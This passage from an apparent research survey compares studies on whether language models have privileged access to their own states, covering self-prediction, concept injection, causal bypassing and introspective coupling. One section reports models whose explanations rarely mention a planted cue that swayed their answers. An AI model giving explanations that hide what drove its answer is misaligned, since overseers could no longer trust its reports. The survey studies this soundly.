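The advantage is consistent but small. An explanation from another model family provides between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The differences are also smaller when measured in accuracy instead of NSG. Observers are right about 71% of the time without an explanation, so 4.3 points of NSG correspond to roughly 1.2 points of accuracy, and Gemma's 1.7 points to about half a point.

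Some of this advantage could come from the chain of reasoning that many of these models write out before they reply. A model that has this text in its context when it explains its answer can summarise it, which gives it an advantage over models without the text. Summarising the text would require no access to activations.

Two results suggest that written reasoning doesn't fully explain the advantage. Gemma 3 models don't produce a separate chain of reasoning, and they still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five. The researchers also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with each other at four levels of reasoning. With reasoning off, Claude's advantage was 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 to 6.5 at the other three levels. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 without reasoning and 4.7 to 6.6 with it, although the interval for 8.9 is wide. But the order of answer and explanation was random,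 so a model sometimes wrote its explanation first, and that explanation could have served as written reasoning and influenced the answer.

The comparison by Mayne and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, because the outside model explains its own answer, which happens to match the target's, rather than trying to explain the target. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a low salary, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted the target's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

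This shows that the explanations contain something specific to each model. But a model that gives heavy weight to time at the company will tend to mention it whenever it discusses such a case, even if it has no insight into its own decision. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that studies many of the target's answers before trying to explain the target's criteria. Swapping explanations between models in the same family would also help. If Qwen3-14B's explanations predicted Qwen3-32B's answers as well as Qwen3-32B's own explanations did, similarity between the models would be enough to account for the advantage.

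### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain all their results.

| Study | Training | What the model predicts or explains | What the outside model gets | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | On the target's behaviour | A short property of one answer | The same training examples | About 17 points for Llama |
| Song and colleagues (language) | None | Its preference between sentences or words | The same questions | None beyond similarity |
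| Song and colleagues (temperature) | None | The temperature behind a sentence | The sentence and its prompt | None, with accuracy no better than chance |
| Karvonen, Ong and colleagues | On the target's behaviour | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | The same training examples and the target's response | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | None in the main tests | Rates of behaviour across situations | The same questions, asked about itself | 0.02 in correlation |
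| Mayne and colleagues | None | The reasons for an answer | The same question, which it answers the same way | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |

Training matters because a model may have information it doesn't normally report. This could explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage and the two studies by Song and colleagues didn't. Models may not need direct practice at self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words, and the model also learned to answer "What will my first word likely be?" Another model trained on the same examples might have learned the same associations, so this isn't evidence of privileged access. A lack of training can't explain the results of Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who trained their models on nearly 24,000 examples.

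The length of the behaviour better explains that null result. A model can plausibly simulate one word or letter before it replies, but not 30 long responses to an edited prompt. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about tendencies. The computation that produces a single answer represents that answer's properties, so training can teach a model to report them. But no single computation represents how often a model gives in to pushback across a whole subject. Length doesn't explain everything, though, since Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage on hints and Binder and colleagues didn't.

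What the outsider can read also matters. In the experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, both predictors could read the target's response to the original prompt. This gave the outsider some of the information that the target could otherwise have got only by simulating itself. The outsider also only had to answer yes or no, whereas in the planted-hint experiment it had to name the target's answer as well, which favours a model that would give the same answer.

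Similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts could account for much of the advantage in both positive studies in the table, because their main comparisons were with models from other families. It can explain why the same two models showed an advantage on planted hints but not on natural behaviour only if similarity matters more for some tasks than for others. That is possible, since two models may react alike to a renamed parameter but answer an exam question differently.

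An experiment could separate resemblance from self-knowledge by combining the training of Binder and colleagues with the near-identical models of Song and colleagues. Researchers would train two seed variants of one model on the same examples of the first variant's behaviour, then test how well both predict the first variant's answers to prompts that the two answer differently. If the second variant kept predicting its own answers instead, that would be strong evidence that it was simulating itself. If it predicted the first variant's answers as well as the first variant did, the first variant's predictions would give no sign of privileged access.

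## What would count as self-knowledge?

Even if a model predicted its own answers better than a near-identical model did, researchers would disagree about whether it had introspected, because they define introspection differently. Reading a thermometer would count under some definitions, but nobody has yet shown that a language model meets the stricter ones.

To compare the definitions, suppose researchers give a copy of Llama-3.1-8B the target's city direction, and the copy correctly describes it as "city names".

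### What each definition requires

Comşa and Shanahan (2025) give the most permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They require only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link the internal state to the report. The copy meets this definition because its description is accurate and a different direction would have led to a different description.

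Song and colleagues, who ran their temperature experiments in response to this definition, object to it with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. The copy is in a similar position, since the researchers extracted the vector and the copy only had to interpret it.

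Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. They would also be willing to exclude access to very low-level states, such as a shortcut to the value of a single neuron.

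On present evidence, the copy fails this test. Llama-3-8B takes the same vector as input, needs the same compute to run, and describes the target's features about as well. The definition requires the copy to outperform every outside process that uses the same compute or less, so outperforming Qwen3-8B isn't enough. This verdict can be disputed, because the definition doesn't specify whether training compute counts, and one could object that a model with nearly the same history as the target isn't an ordinary third party.

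*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares a model only with an observer who sees its input and output texts. The model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but the observer can't reliably do so. The copy meets this definition because the text of the prompt doesn't reveal which vector the researchers inserted. But any decoder that receives the vector also meets it, so the definition can't distinguish self-decoding from cross-decoding.

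Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and a second-order computation, in which the model represents something about one of its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Everything a language model does is a computation on its hidden states, including judging whether a review is positive, which nobody considers introspection. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them.

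Naming the city feature requires only the first kind of computation. Singh and colleagues discuss experiments of this type. They attribute the copy's advantage to shared coordinates and don't regard it as evidence of introspection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. It must be internal, meaning that the model can't have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must come from a metacognitive representation, which is an internal record that the model is in that state, and not from a direct translation of the state into words. If researchers stimulate a model until it says "love" whatever the prompt, and it completes "I am thinking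 about" with "love", it has met the first three conditions at most.

| Definition | Main requirement | The copy that names its city feature |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan | An accurate report caused by the state | Passes |
| Aoki and colleagues | Information in the internal states that the text doesn't reveal | Passes, but so does any decoder with the vector |
| Song and colleagues | More reliable than any outside process of equal or lower cost | Fails, because Llama-3-8B does as well |
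| Lindsey | Accurate, grounded, internal and metacognitive | Accurate and grounded, but a direct translation |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a second-order computation | Neither shown |

A model may be able to answer questions about its activations without consulting them. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models saw sentences with labels computed from a direction in their own activations, then had to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input embeddings did as well as the models. When they trained the direction on scrambled data, which broke its connection with the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

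Aoki and colleagues found something similar for control of internal states. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score to maximise, computed from their activations. Because the text stayed the same, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations. Some settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

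### Self-modelling and introspective awareness

Lindsey accepts that a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions helps it predict its behaviour, but calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

One reason is that the predictions are about dispositions, such as "in this situation, I would answer that way," which a model can know without knowing anything about its present state. In the test by Binder and colleagues, a model could work out that it would answer "Rhine" and report the second letter without keeping any record that it is working something out. Lindsey also cites Song, Mahowald and Hu, who found no self-advantage beyond what similarity between models explains.

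In an earlier case study that Lindsey cites, the circuit that determines whether a model knows a person or thing appeared to operate separately from the circuits that retrieve facts about it. A model can therefore report correctly that it knows who someone is without inspecting what it knows about them.

The distinction is partly terminological, since self-modelling can still give a model information that an outsider lacks. But it affects what we can learn from the model's report. On the hint task, a copy that simulates itself can report that removing the hint would change its answer from B to A, without having registered the hint's influence while answering the original question.

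### Adding a concept while the model runs

To test for awareness of a current state, Lindsey puts a known state into a model and asks about it. The first step is to obtain a vector for a word such as "bread". Lindsey records the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for other words. The model then reads a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, which asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds the vector *v* to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

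$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The model reports nothing when the strength α is too low, and rambles about the concept or produces garbled text when α is too high.

A trial counts as a success only if the model says it detects an injected thought, names it correctly, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

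Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could be up to about 3%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The ranges in the table cover the layers where the vector was injected, and its rates exclude incoherent replies.

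| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% (best layer) | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

To test whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect it would be the easiest way to bring it up. So Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

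Random vectors had to be longer than the usual concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that detection depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of equal length can disrupt a computation by different amounts, so matching length isn't a complete control.

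The ability also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Base models, which are not trained as assistants, often gave false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

In another experiment, Lindsey asks the model about its own reply rather than about an injected thought. The model reads a sentence and has to reply with the word that comes to mind, but Lindsey forces the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually apologises for the accident. If Lindsey injects the "bread" vector while the model reads the sentence, the model apologises less often and sometimes invents a reason for having thought of bread. An unrelated vector has less effect, and injecting "bread" after the forced reply doesn't reduce the apologies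 in the same way. The model apparently uses its activations from before the reply to judge whether the word was its own.

### Why a supplied vector tests something else

Concept injection works almost the same way as the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. Both methods add a vector to the residual stream of a running model, which then writes about it, but they differ in what the model has to work out.

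A decoder's prompt is a question about what a vector means, with the vector inserted at a marked position in place of a word. There is always a vector to describe, so the decoder never has to distinguish a disturbance in its own processing from ordinary input. The vector also comes from a run that has already finished, and the decoder's task would be the same if the vector came from another model.

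In concept injection, the prompt is the same whether or not a concept is injected, so the text doesn't indicate the right answer. The model has to detect, during the same run, that its activations differ from what they would normally be in that context, and use this information in its answer. So only concept injection tests whether a model monitors an ongoing computation. Lindsey makes a similar point about Patchscopes and SelfIE, which use a model's access to its own states but in a sense trick it into analysing them without being aware of it.

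The two kinds of experiment also have nearly opposite results. A model with an injected concept often notices something but can't describe it, while a decoder can describe a vector without noticing anything. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was.

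They conclude that detection doesn't depend on the content of the injected thought. On their account, a model names the right concept because the vector is still making it more likely to talk about that concept. In another test, they had the model say the concept word before they asked the question. This raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4, still with no false alarms.

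Concept injection doesn't clearly meet the standard of Song and colleagues, although Lindsey finds their definition more compelling than the permissive one. A third party who sees only the text can do no better than guess whether a concept was injected, but one who could measure the activations might do very well, perhaps just by checking whether they are unusually long. Whether a model that notices 20% of injections has privileged access therefore depends on whether the third party has access to the activations. In comparisons between decoders, every decoder has that access.

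### Is noticing an anomaly enough?

The main objection to concept injection is that a model may detect only that something is odd. In Lindsey's test, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with unaltered activations and a strange instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X."

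Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also reported injected thoughts on many trials with the strange instruction. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey tested.

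One reply is that noticing an anomaly in one's own state is a modest form of introspection. Lindsey's fourth condition requires a model only to register some property of an injected thought, such as its being unusual in the context. An instruction to be obsessed with sushi puts a model into an unusual state, so a model that then reports an injected thought is wrong about the cause but may be right that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a genuine monitor could represent its states without knowing where they came from.

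Their deeper objection is that a much simpler mechanism could produce the same reports. For example, a rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it wouldn't represent the activation as a state of the model. To distinguish it from a mechanism that does, researchers would need to test whether the model uses the signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and whether the signal responds to other kinds of abnormal processing.

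In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced a path from the injected vector to the model's decision. Soon after the injection, the vector activates features called evidence carriers, which suppress "gate" features in later layers. When the researchers removed evidence carriers, the gates became more active. Some of the features that feed into the path depend on the concept, such as food features for "bread", and others don't. This mechanism is more complex than a single threshold, but it is compatible with a sophisticated anomaly detector.

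Lederman and Mahowald's controls suggest that part of the effect is not specific to the self. At many layers, an injection made Qwen3-235B as likely to report a thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the layers where it distinguished the two, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than it made either of those claims, so the effect at those layers seems real but smaller than the raw detection rate.

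### Do decisions and reports share a cause?

Many other introspection experiments train a model to have some property and then ask about it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a problem with this design. If training makes a model take risks and also makes it describe itself as a risk-taker, the description is accurate but doesn't depend on the tendency. They call this causal bypassing and consider concept injection the only earlier experiment that effectively ruled it out.

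Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for bypassing in the weights. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 characters. Each character has five hidden weights *p*, and the model learns to choose the product *x* with the higher value of

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where each attribute $x_i$, such as price or noise, ranges from $a_i^{\min}$ to $a_i^{\max}$. Suppose that only two weights matter, −100 for price and 40 for capacity. A washing machine 20% of the way up the price range and halfway up the capacity range has a value of −20 + 20 = 0. One at 50% and 90% has a value of −50 + 36 = −14, so the model should choose the first.

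The training data contained only choices, not the weights. The researchers estimated the weights the model was using from its choices, then asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, its choices fitted the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model had learned to report its preferences without being trained to do so.

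To compare the mechanisms, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small LoRA adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the adapter on the 1,000-step model reported its preferences inaccurately, and the adapter on the 3,000-step model reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate adapters needed one-eighth to one-twelfth as many matrices as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

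The accurate reporters therefore seem to draw on much the same stored preferences when they choose and when they report. A comparison of decoders can't reveal this, because two decoders that both output that a character cares most about price get the same score, even if one uses the preference that drives the choices and the other has learned a separate fact about it.

The method can tell groups of models apart but not individual models, because their scores overlap. All the models that report accurately are also built on the 3,000-step model, so some of the difference could come from other effects of longer training. Because the model reports in a separate conversation, the result is about a stable preference. It is evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show that the model monitors a decision while making it.

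### Training reports to follow the signal

Bypassing can also occur when a model reports on its current run. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to city names, and a model learns to report the neuron's value. The model could read the neuron, or it could report a high value whenever the text contains a city name. Both strategies work on ordinary text. If researchers set the neuron to zero while the text still contains "Tokyo", only a model that reads the neuron will report zero.

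Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, ran this test on hundreds of fine-tuned models. Most of their main results are for Llama-3.2-1B, which had to report the values of single neurons or attention weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, its reports correlated highly with natural values. When the researchers replaced those values, the reports matched the new ones well only for early layers and tokens close to the question, with correlations of up to 0.86. For late layers and earlier tokens, the reports were no better than chance.

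The remedy was to include replaced values in the training:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and replaced values, and *w* sets the balance between them. The last term keeps the model's ordinary predictions close to what they were. Training with this loss removed most of the bypassing without making reports of natural values worse. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

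Tang and colleagues also applied the fine-tuning only to the question, leaving the model unchanged while it read the text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model then failed to follow replaced values even in early layers. The model seems to need changes in how it processes the text before it can read such a signal reliably, which counts against the idea that the information was available to it all along.

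They say that their results neither support nor refute privileged access, and that reporting a neuron's value is a direct translation, so it wouldn't satisfy Lindsey's fourth condition. But their test addresses a limitation of decoder scores. A decoder could score highly on natural activations by mostly predicting what the activation should be from the rest of its prompt. In the patching experiment, for example, the copies did almost as well without the vector. Inserting a vector that conflicts with the prompt would show whether the decoder follows the vector or the prompt.

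### A control for claims about causes

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that finding the right information inside a model, or changing the model's output by editing an activation, should count as proof that the model uses that information only if there is a control. The control goes through the same procedure with the identity of the information removed.

The test case is a multiple-choice question with a planted cue, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. In three models, the cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of their explanations. The cue could still affect an explanation that didn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for its influence inside the models.

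In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the answer into the explanation, which moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the patching itself, so the result is little evidence that the explanation can use the cue.

For the main test, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that predicts which option the cue named, erased it from the activation where the model gives its answer, and measured how far the explanation's next-word probabilities shifted. A shift of 1 would equal the effect of really changing the cue. To pass, the effect θ must be distinguishable from zero, and the effect θ₀ of a control direction must be clearly less than half as large:

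$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|} < 0.5$$

with the whole 95% interval for *R* below the limit. The control's own effect must also be close to zero on the same scale.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.0028, or about 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue. It was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction with similar statistical properties, a control that many studies would accept as sufficient. However, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed. Llama-3.2-1B, which was added later, passed when Eftekharizadeh swapped the cue information instead of erasing it. But in that test, the edits to the cue direction were about 3 times as large as those to the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those to the random one, which could explain the difference.

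A failed control means only that the tested route is "not established", because the explanation might use the cue in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. Another weakness of the design is that changing the cue changes both which option the expert chose and whether the expert agrees with the model's answer.

When a decoder correctly names a concept from an activation, this shows that the information is present, but not that the target model used it, even if the decoder outscores another one. Similarly, in Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues, yet there was no good evidence that the explanation used it.

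## Do a model's explanations follow changes in its own behaviour?

If a model's explanations of its behaviour draw on whatever produces that behaviour, they should change when the behaviour does. A model that has only memorised facts about itself would keep describing its old behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo and colleagues trained models to explain their own former behaviour, then tested whether the explanations better matched the former or the present behaviour. With the right training, the explanations better matched the present behaviour, an effect the researchers call introspective coupling.

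### Training on explanations of a former self

Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B and a version of the planted-hint task. The researchers fine-tune the model on correct explanations of its original answers, such as "would change to A". This training also alters the model's ordinary answers, so they add a penalty that keeps the answers close to the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)\sim E_0}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B_0}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

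The first term is small when the trained model *M* gives a high probability to the explanations $E_0$ of the original model $M_0$. The second term compares the probabilities the two models give to answers to the ordinary prompts in $B_0$, and is zero when those probabilities match. If the original model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. λ is 1 in the main experiments, so this would add 0.19 to the loss.

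The penalty reduces the drift in behaviour without eliminating it. The experiment needs some drift, because if the behaviour stayed exactly the same, the same explanations would be correct for both models.

Behavioural Match is the share of test examples on which the trained model gives the same answers as the original model, both with the hint and without it. Explanation Match is the share on which the trained model's explanation exactly matches the correct explanation of a given model's behaviour. The researchers compute it once for the original model's behaviour and once for the trained model's own.

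Take the question about the first US president, with a hint that points to the wrong answer, B. Suppose that training has made the model less easily swayed:

| | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | B | A | Would change to A |
| Trained model | A | A | Would not change from A |

If the trained model now replies that its answer would stay A, its explanation matches its present behaviour, not its former behaviour. The example scores 0 on Behavioural Match because the answers with the hint differ.

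### Explanations side with the present model

Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three tasks. In the moral-judgement task, the model reads a Reddit post and decides whether its author is in the wrong. The researchers remove a system prompt that introduces the post. In the refusal task, they remove a description of the user, such as an assistant at a children's homework club, and another model judges whether the reply is a refusal. The last column covers only test examples where the model's present and former behaviour require different explanations.

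| Task | Answers the model can give | Explanation sides with present behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | A, B, C or D | 79% |
| Moral judgement | In the wrong or not | 82% |
| Refusal | Refuse or comply | 63% |

All the explanations used in training described the original model, so a model that had only learned to reproduce them would give explanations that match the original behaviour. The refusal result is the weakest. Removing the description almost never turned a helpful reply into a refusal, and the model never learned to predict that outcome.

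On the hint task, the explanations matched the model's present behaviour on about 88% of examples and its former behaviour on 78.5%. The gap depends only on examples where the correct explanations differ:

$$\text{present match} - \text{former match} = d\,(s - o)$$

Here *d* is the share of such examples, *s* is the fraction of them on which the explanation fits the present behaviour, and *o* is the fraction on which it fits the former behaviour. If *s* is 0.79 and *o* is the remaining 0.21, then *d* is about 16%, or about 230 of the roughly 1,400 test questions, which is enough to rule out chance. The effect also appeared on the hint task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two other Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

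When the researchers removed the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the model's earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. Behavioural Match on the training data fell from 86% to about 54%. A weak penalty (λ of about 0.005) was enough to restore the effect.

### Is the new behaviour just easier to explain?

Training might have made the model's behaviour more regular, and so easier for any explainer to predict, without any special connection between the model and its own answers. In the most obvious version, the model would ignore every hint and always report that nothing would change. Guo and colleagues rule out this version, because the trained model predicted both changed and unchanged answers well, with F1 scores above 88 for each.

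As a more general check, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the new model's explanations, with a penalty to keep its answers close to the new model's. This outside explainer scored 78.5% on the new model, the same score the new model had got on the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn than the original behaviour. The new model scored about 88% on itself, although, unlike the outside explainer, it had never been trained on explanations of its new behaviour.

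This control comes close to the comparison missing from most research on self-prediction, since the outside model starts from the target's ancestor and is trained on correct explanations of the target. It still scores almost 10 points lower. This seems to be because its explanations, like the target's, fitted its own behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to explain.

### Which follows which?

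The main experiment leaves some doubt about the direction of the effect. Learning to say "without the hint, the answer would be A" could make a model more likely to answer A, in which case its behaviour would be following its explanations.

The researchers tested this by directly changing a model's behaviour. While training Qwen on hint explanations, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as one about the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases", but gave it no explanations for these questions. The model still explained its behaviour on them correctly 90.5% of the time. A model trained only on the hint task explained this new behaviour no better than chance.

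The model also got 79.8% right on nonsense questions it had never encountered. It usually follows the hint on these questions, so the hard part is naming the answer it would have given without the hint. Those answers are arbitrary and spread almost evenly over the four letters. The original Qwen, given a few worked examples, named its own unhinted answer only 23.8% of the time. General knowledge can't help with such questions, so the trained model is very probably working out its own answer and reporting it.

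A twin trained on the same nonsense answers would be a better comparison than the model that never saw them. The twin would have learned the same answers to the familiar questions and might explain them equally well. Its arbitrary guesses on new questions might differ from the original model's, and only then would the comparison reveal an advantage specific to the model itself.

More realistic training gave similar results. The researchers mixed in ordinary chat logs, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals, each of which shifted the model's behaviour on the hint or refusal task. In all four cases, the explanations fitted the shifted behaviour better than the original.

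### Patching the answer and the explanation together

The patching experiment on the hint task tested whether the same internal computation produces the model's answers and its explanations. For each patch, the researchers measured how far it pushed the output towards that of the source, the prompt the activations came from:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{unpatched}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

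Here ℓ is the model's score for an output before it converts scores to probabilities. If that score is 2 without the patch, 6 in the source run and 4 with the patch, the shift is 0.5. Shifts in the answer and in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 for the model trained without it and 0.20 for the original Qwen.

These figures concern the answer the model gives with the hint present. The evidence is much weaker for its answer without the hint, which the model also has to work out to explain itself. Patches from a prompt where the hint matters into one where it doesn't changed the no-hint answer and the explanation together, but patches in the opposite direction did not show this link. The measurement is noisier because the researchers had to patch the last ten tokens, which the two prompts don't share. They have no explanation for the difference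 between the two directions.

### Labels from another model

Guo and colleagues also replaced some or all of Qwen's training explanations with explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour, while still using the penalty to keep Qwen's answers near their original values. Even when trained only on explanations of Llama's behaviour, Qwen described its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its score on itself fell from 88% to 69%.

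This is hard to explain as knowledge acquired in training, since the training data was about a different model. Qwen seems to learn from the format of the question what sort of thing to report, and it then fills in its own answer. Developers might therefore be able to reuse one set of explanations across several models.

### When does coupling appear?

Guo and colleagues suggest that coupling depends on whether the training explanations stay similar to the model's current behaviour throughout training. In an earlier version of their abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICML, they wrote that coupling occurs "only when" this condition holds. They dropped the "only" in the later version, and the reason is apparent from some of their own results.

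The best support comes from an experiment in which the explanations used for training were rewritten at every step, so that a chosen fraction fitted the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or below, the trained model's explanations fitted neither its current nor its original behaviour. Behavioural Match with the original stayed at about 50% throughout, so closeness to the original model can't explain the difference. But the correct training explanations came from the model's current behaviour, so it is not surprising that a model trained mostly on them described that behaviour. The threshold is more informative, but it may not be general. At the learning rate used elsewhere in the study, which was a fifth as high, wrong explanations did much less damage. Llama's explanations produced coupling even though they fitted Qwen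 only about half the time.

Varying the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, gave direct evidence against the account. The researchers tried six rates. At the lowest, 0.000005, there was no gap between present and former match. As the rate rose to 0.0001, the model drifted further from the behaviour described in its training data, so on this account the gap should have closed. It widened instead, although both scores fell. Part of the widening is arithmetic, because more drift means a larger *d*, which enlarges the gap even if the explanations match the present behaviour over the former no more often than before. But for there to be a gap to enlarge, the explanations still had to match the present behaviour more often than the former, which the account doesn't predict.

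The size of the trained update matters too. With LoRA, the gap was absent or slightly negative up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256. The low-rank models had also drifted, so a lack of drift doesn't explain the missing gap. Rank might help explain why Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B at rank 64, found that it predicted itself no better than Llama predicted it. Their task was far more varied, so rank may have had nothing to do with their result, but repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning would be a simple way to check.

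### Comparing a model with its former self

In the original planted-hint experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, Qwen and Llama differed in what they knew, how they reacted to hints and how well they explained any model. Comparing one model's explanations with both its present and former behaviour avoids most of these differences. The explainer's general skill affects both scores, and because the two versions share nearly all their knowledge and habits, a good understanding of how such models behave would also help with both. What the explainer learned from the training explanations favours the former version. An advantage for the present version must therefore come from something that distinguishes it from the former one and that the training explanations didn't supply.

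This could simply be because the model can run the question again. A model that works out its own answer will automatically describe its current behaviour, without representing that it has changed. Guo and colleagues regard their result as a different and potentially stronger form of privileged access, but they don't claim that the model has metacognitive awareness.

Other studies show that coupling can't be taken for granted. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The training also changed this tendency. Llama-3.3-70B's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with its behaviour after training and 0.74 with its behaviour before. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions were closer to its old behaviour, with a correlation of 0.95, than to its new behaviour, at 0.85. For the other two models,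 the two correlations were almost equal. The predictions may not have consistently matched the models' new behaviour because a tendency across many questions is harder to work out on the spot than a single answer.

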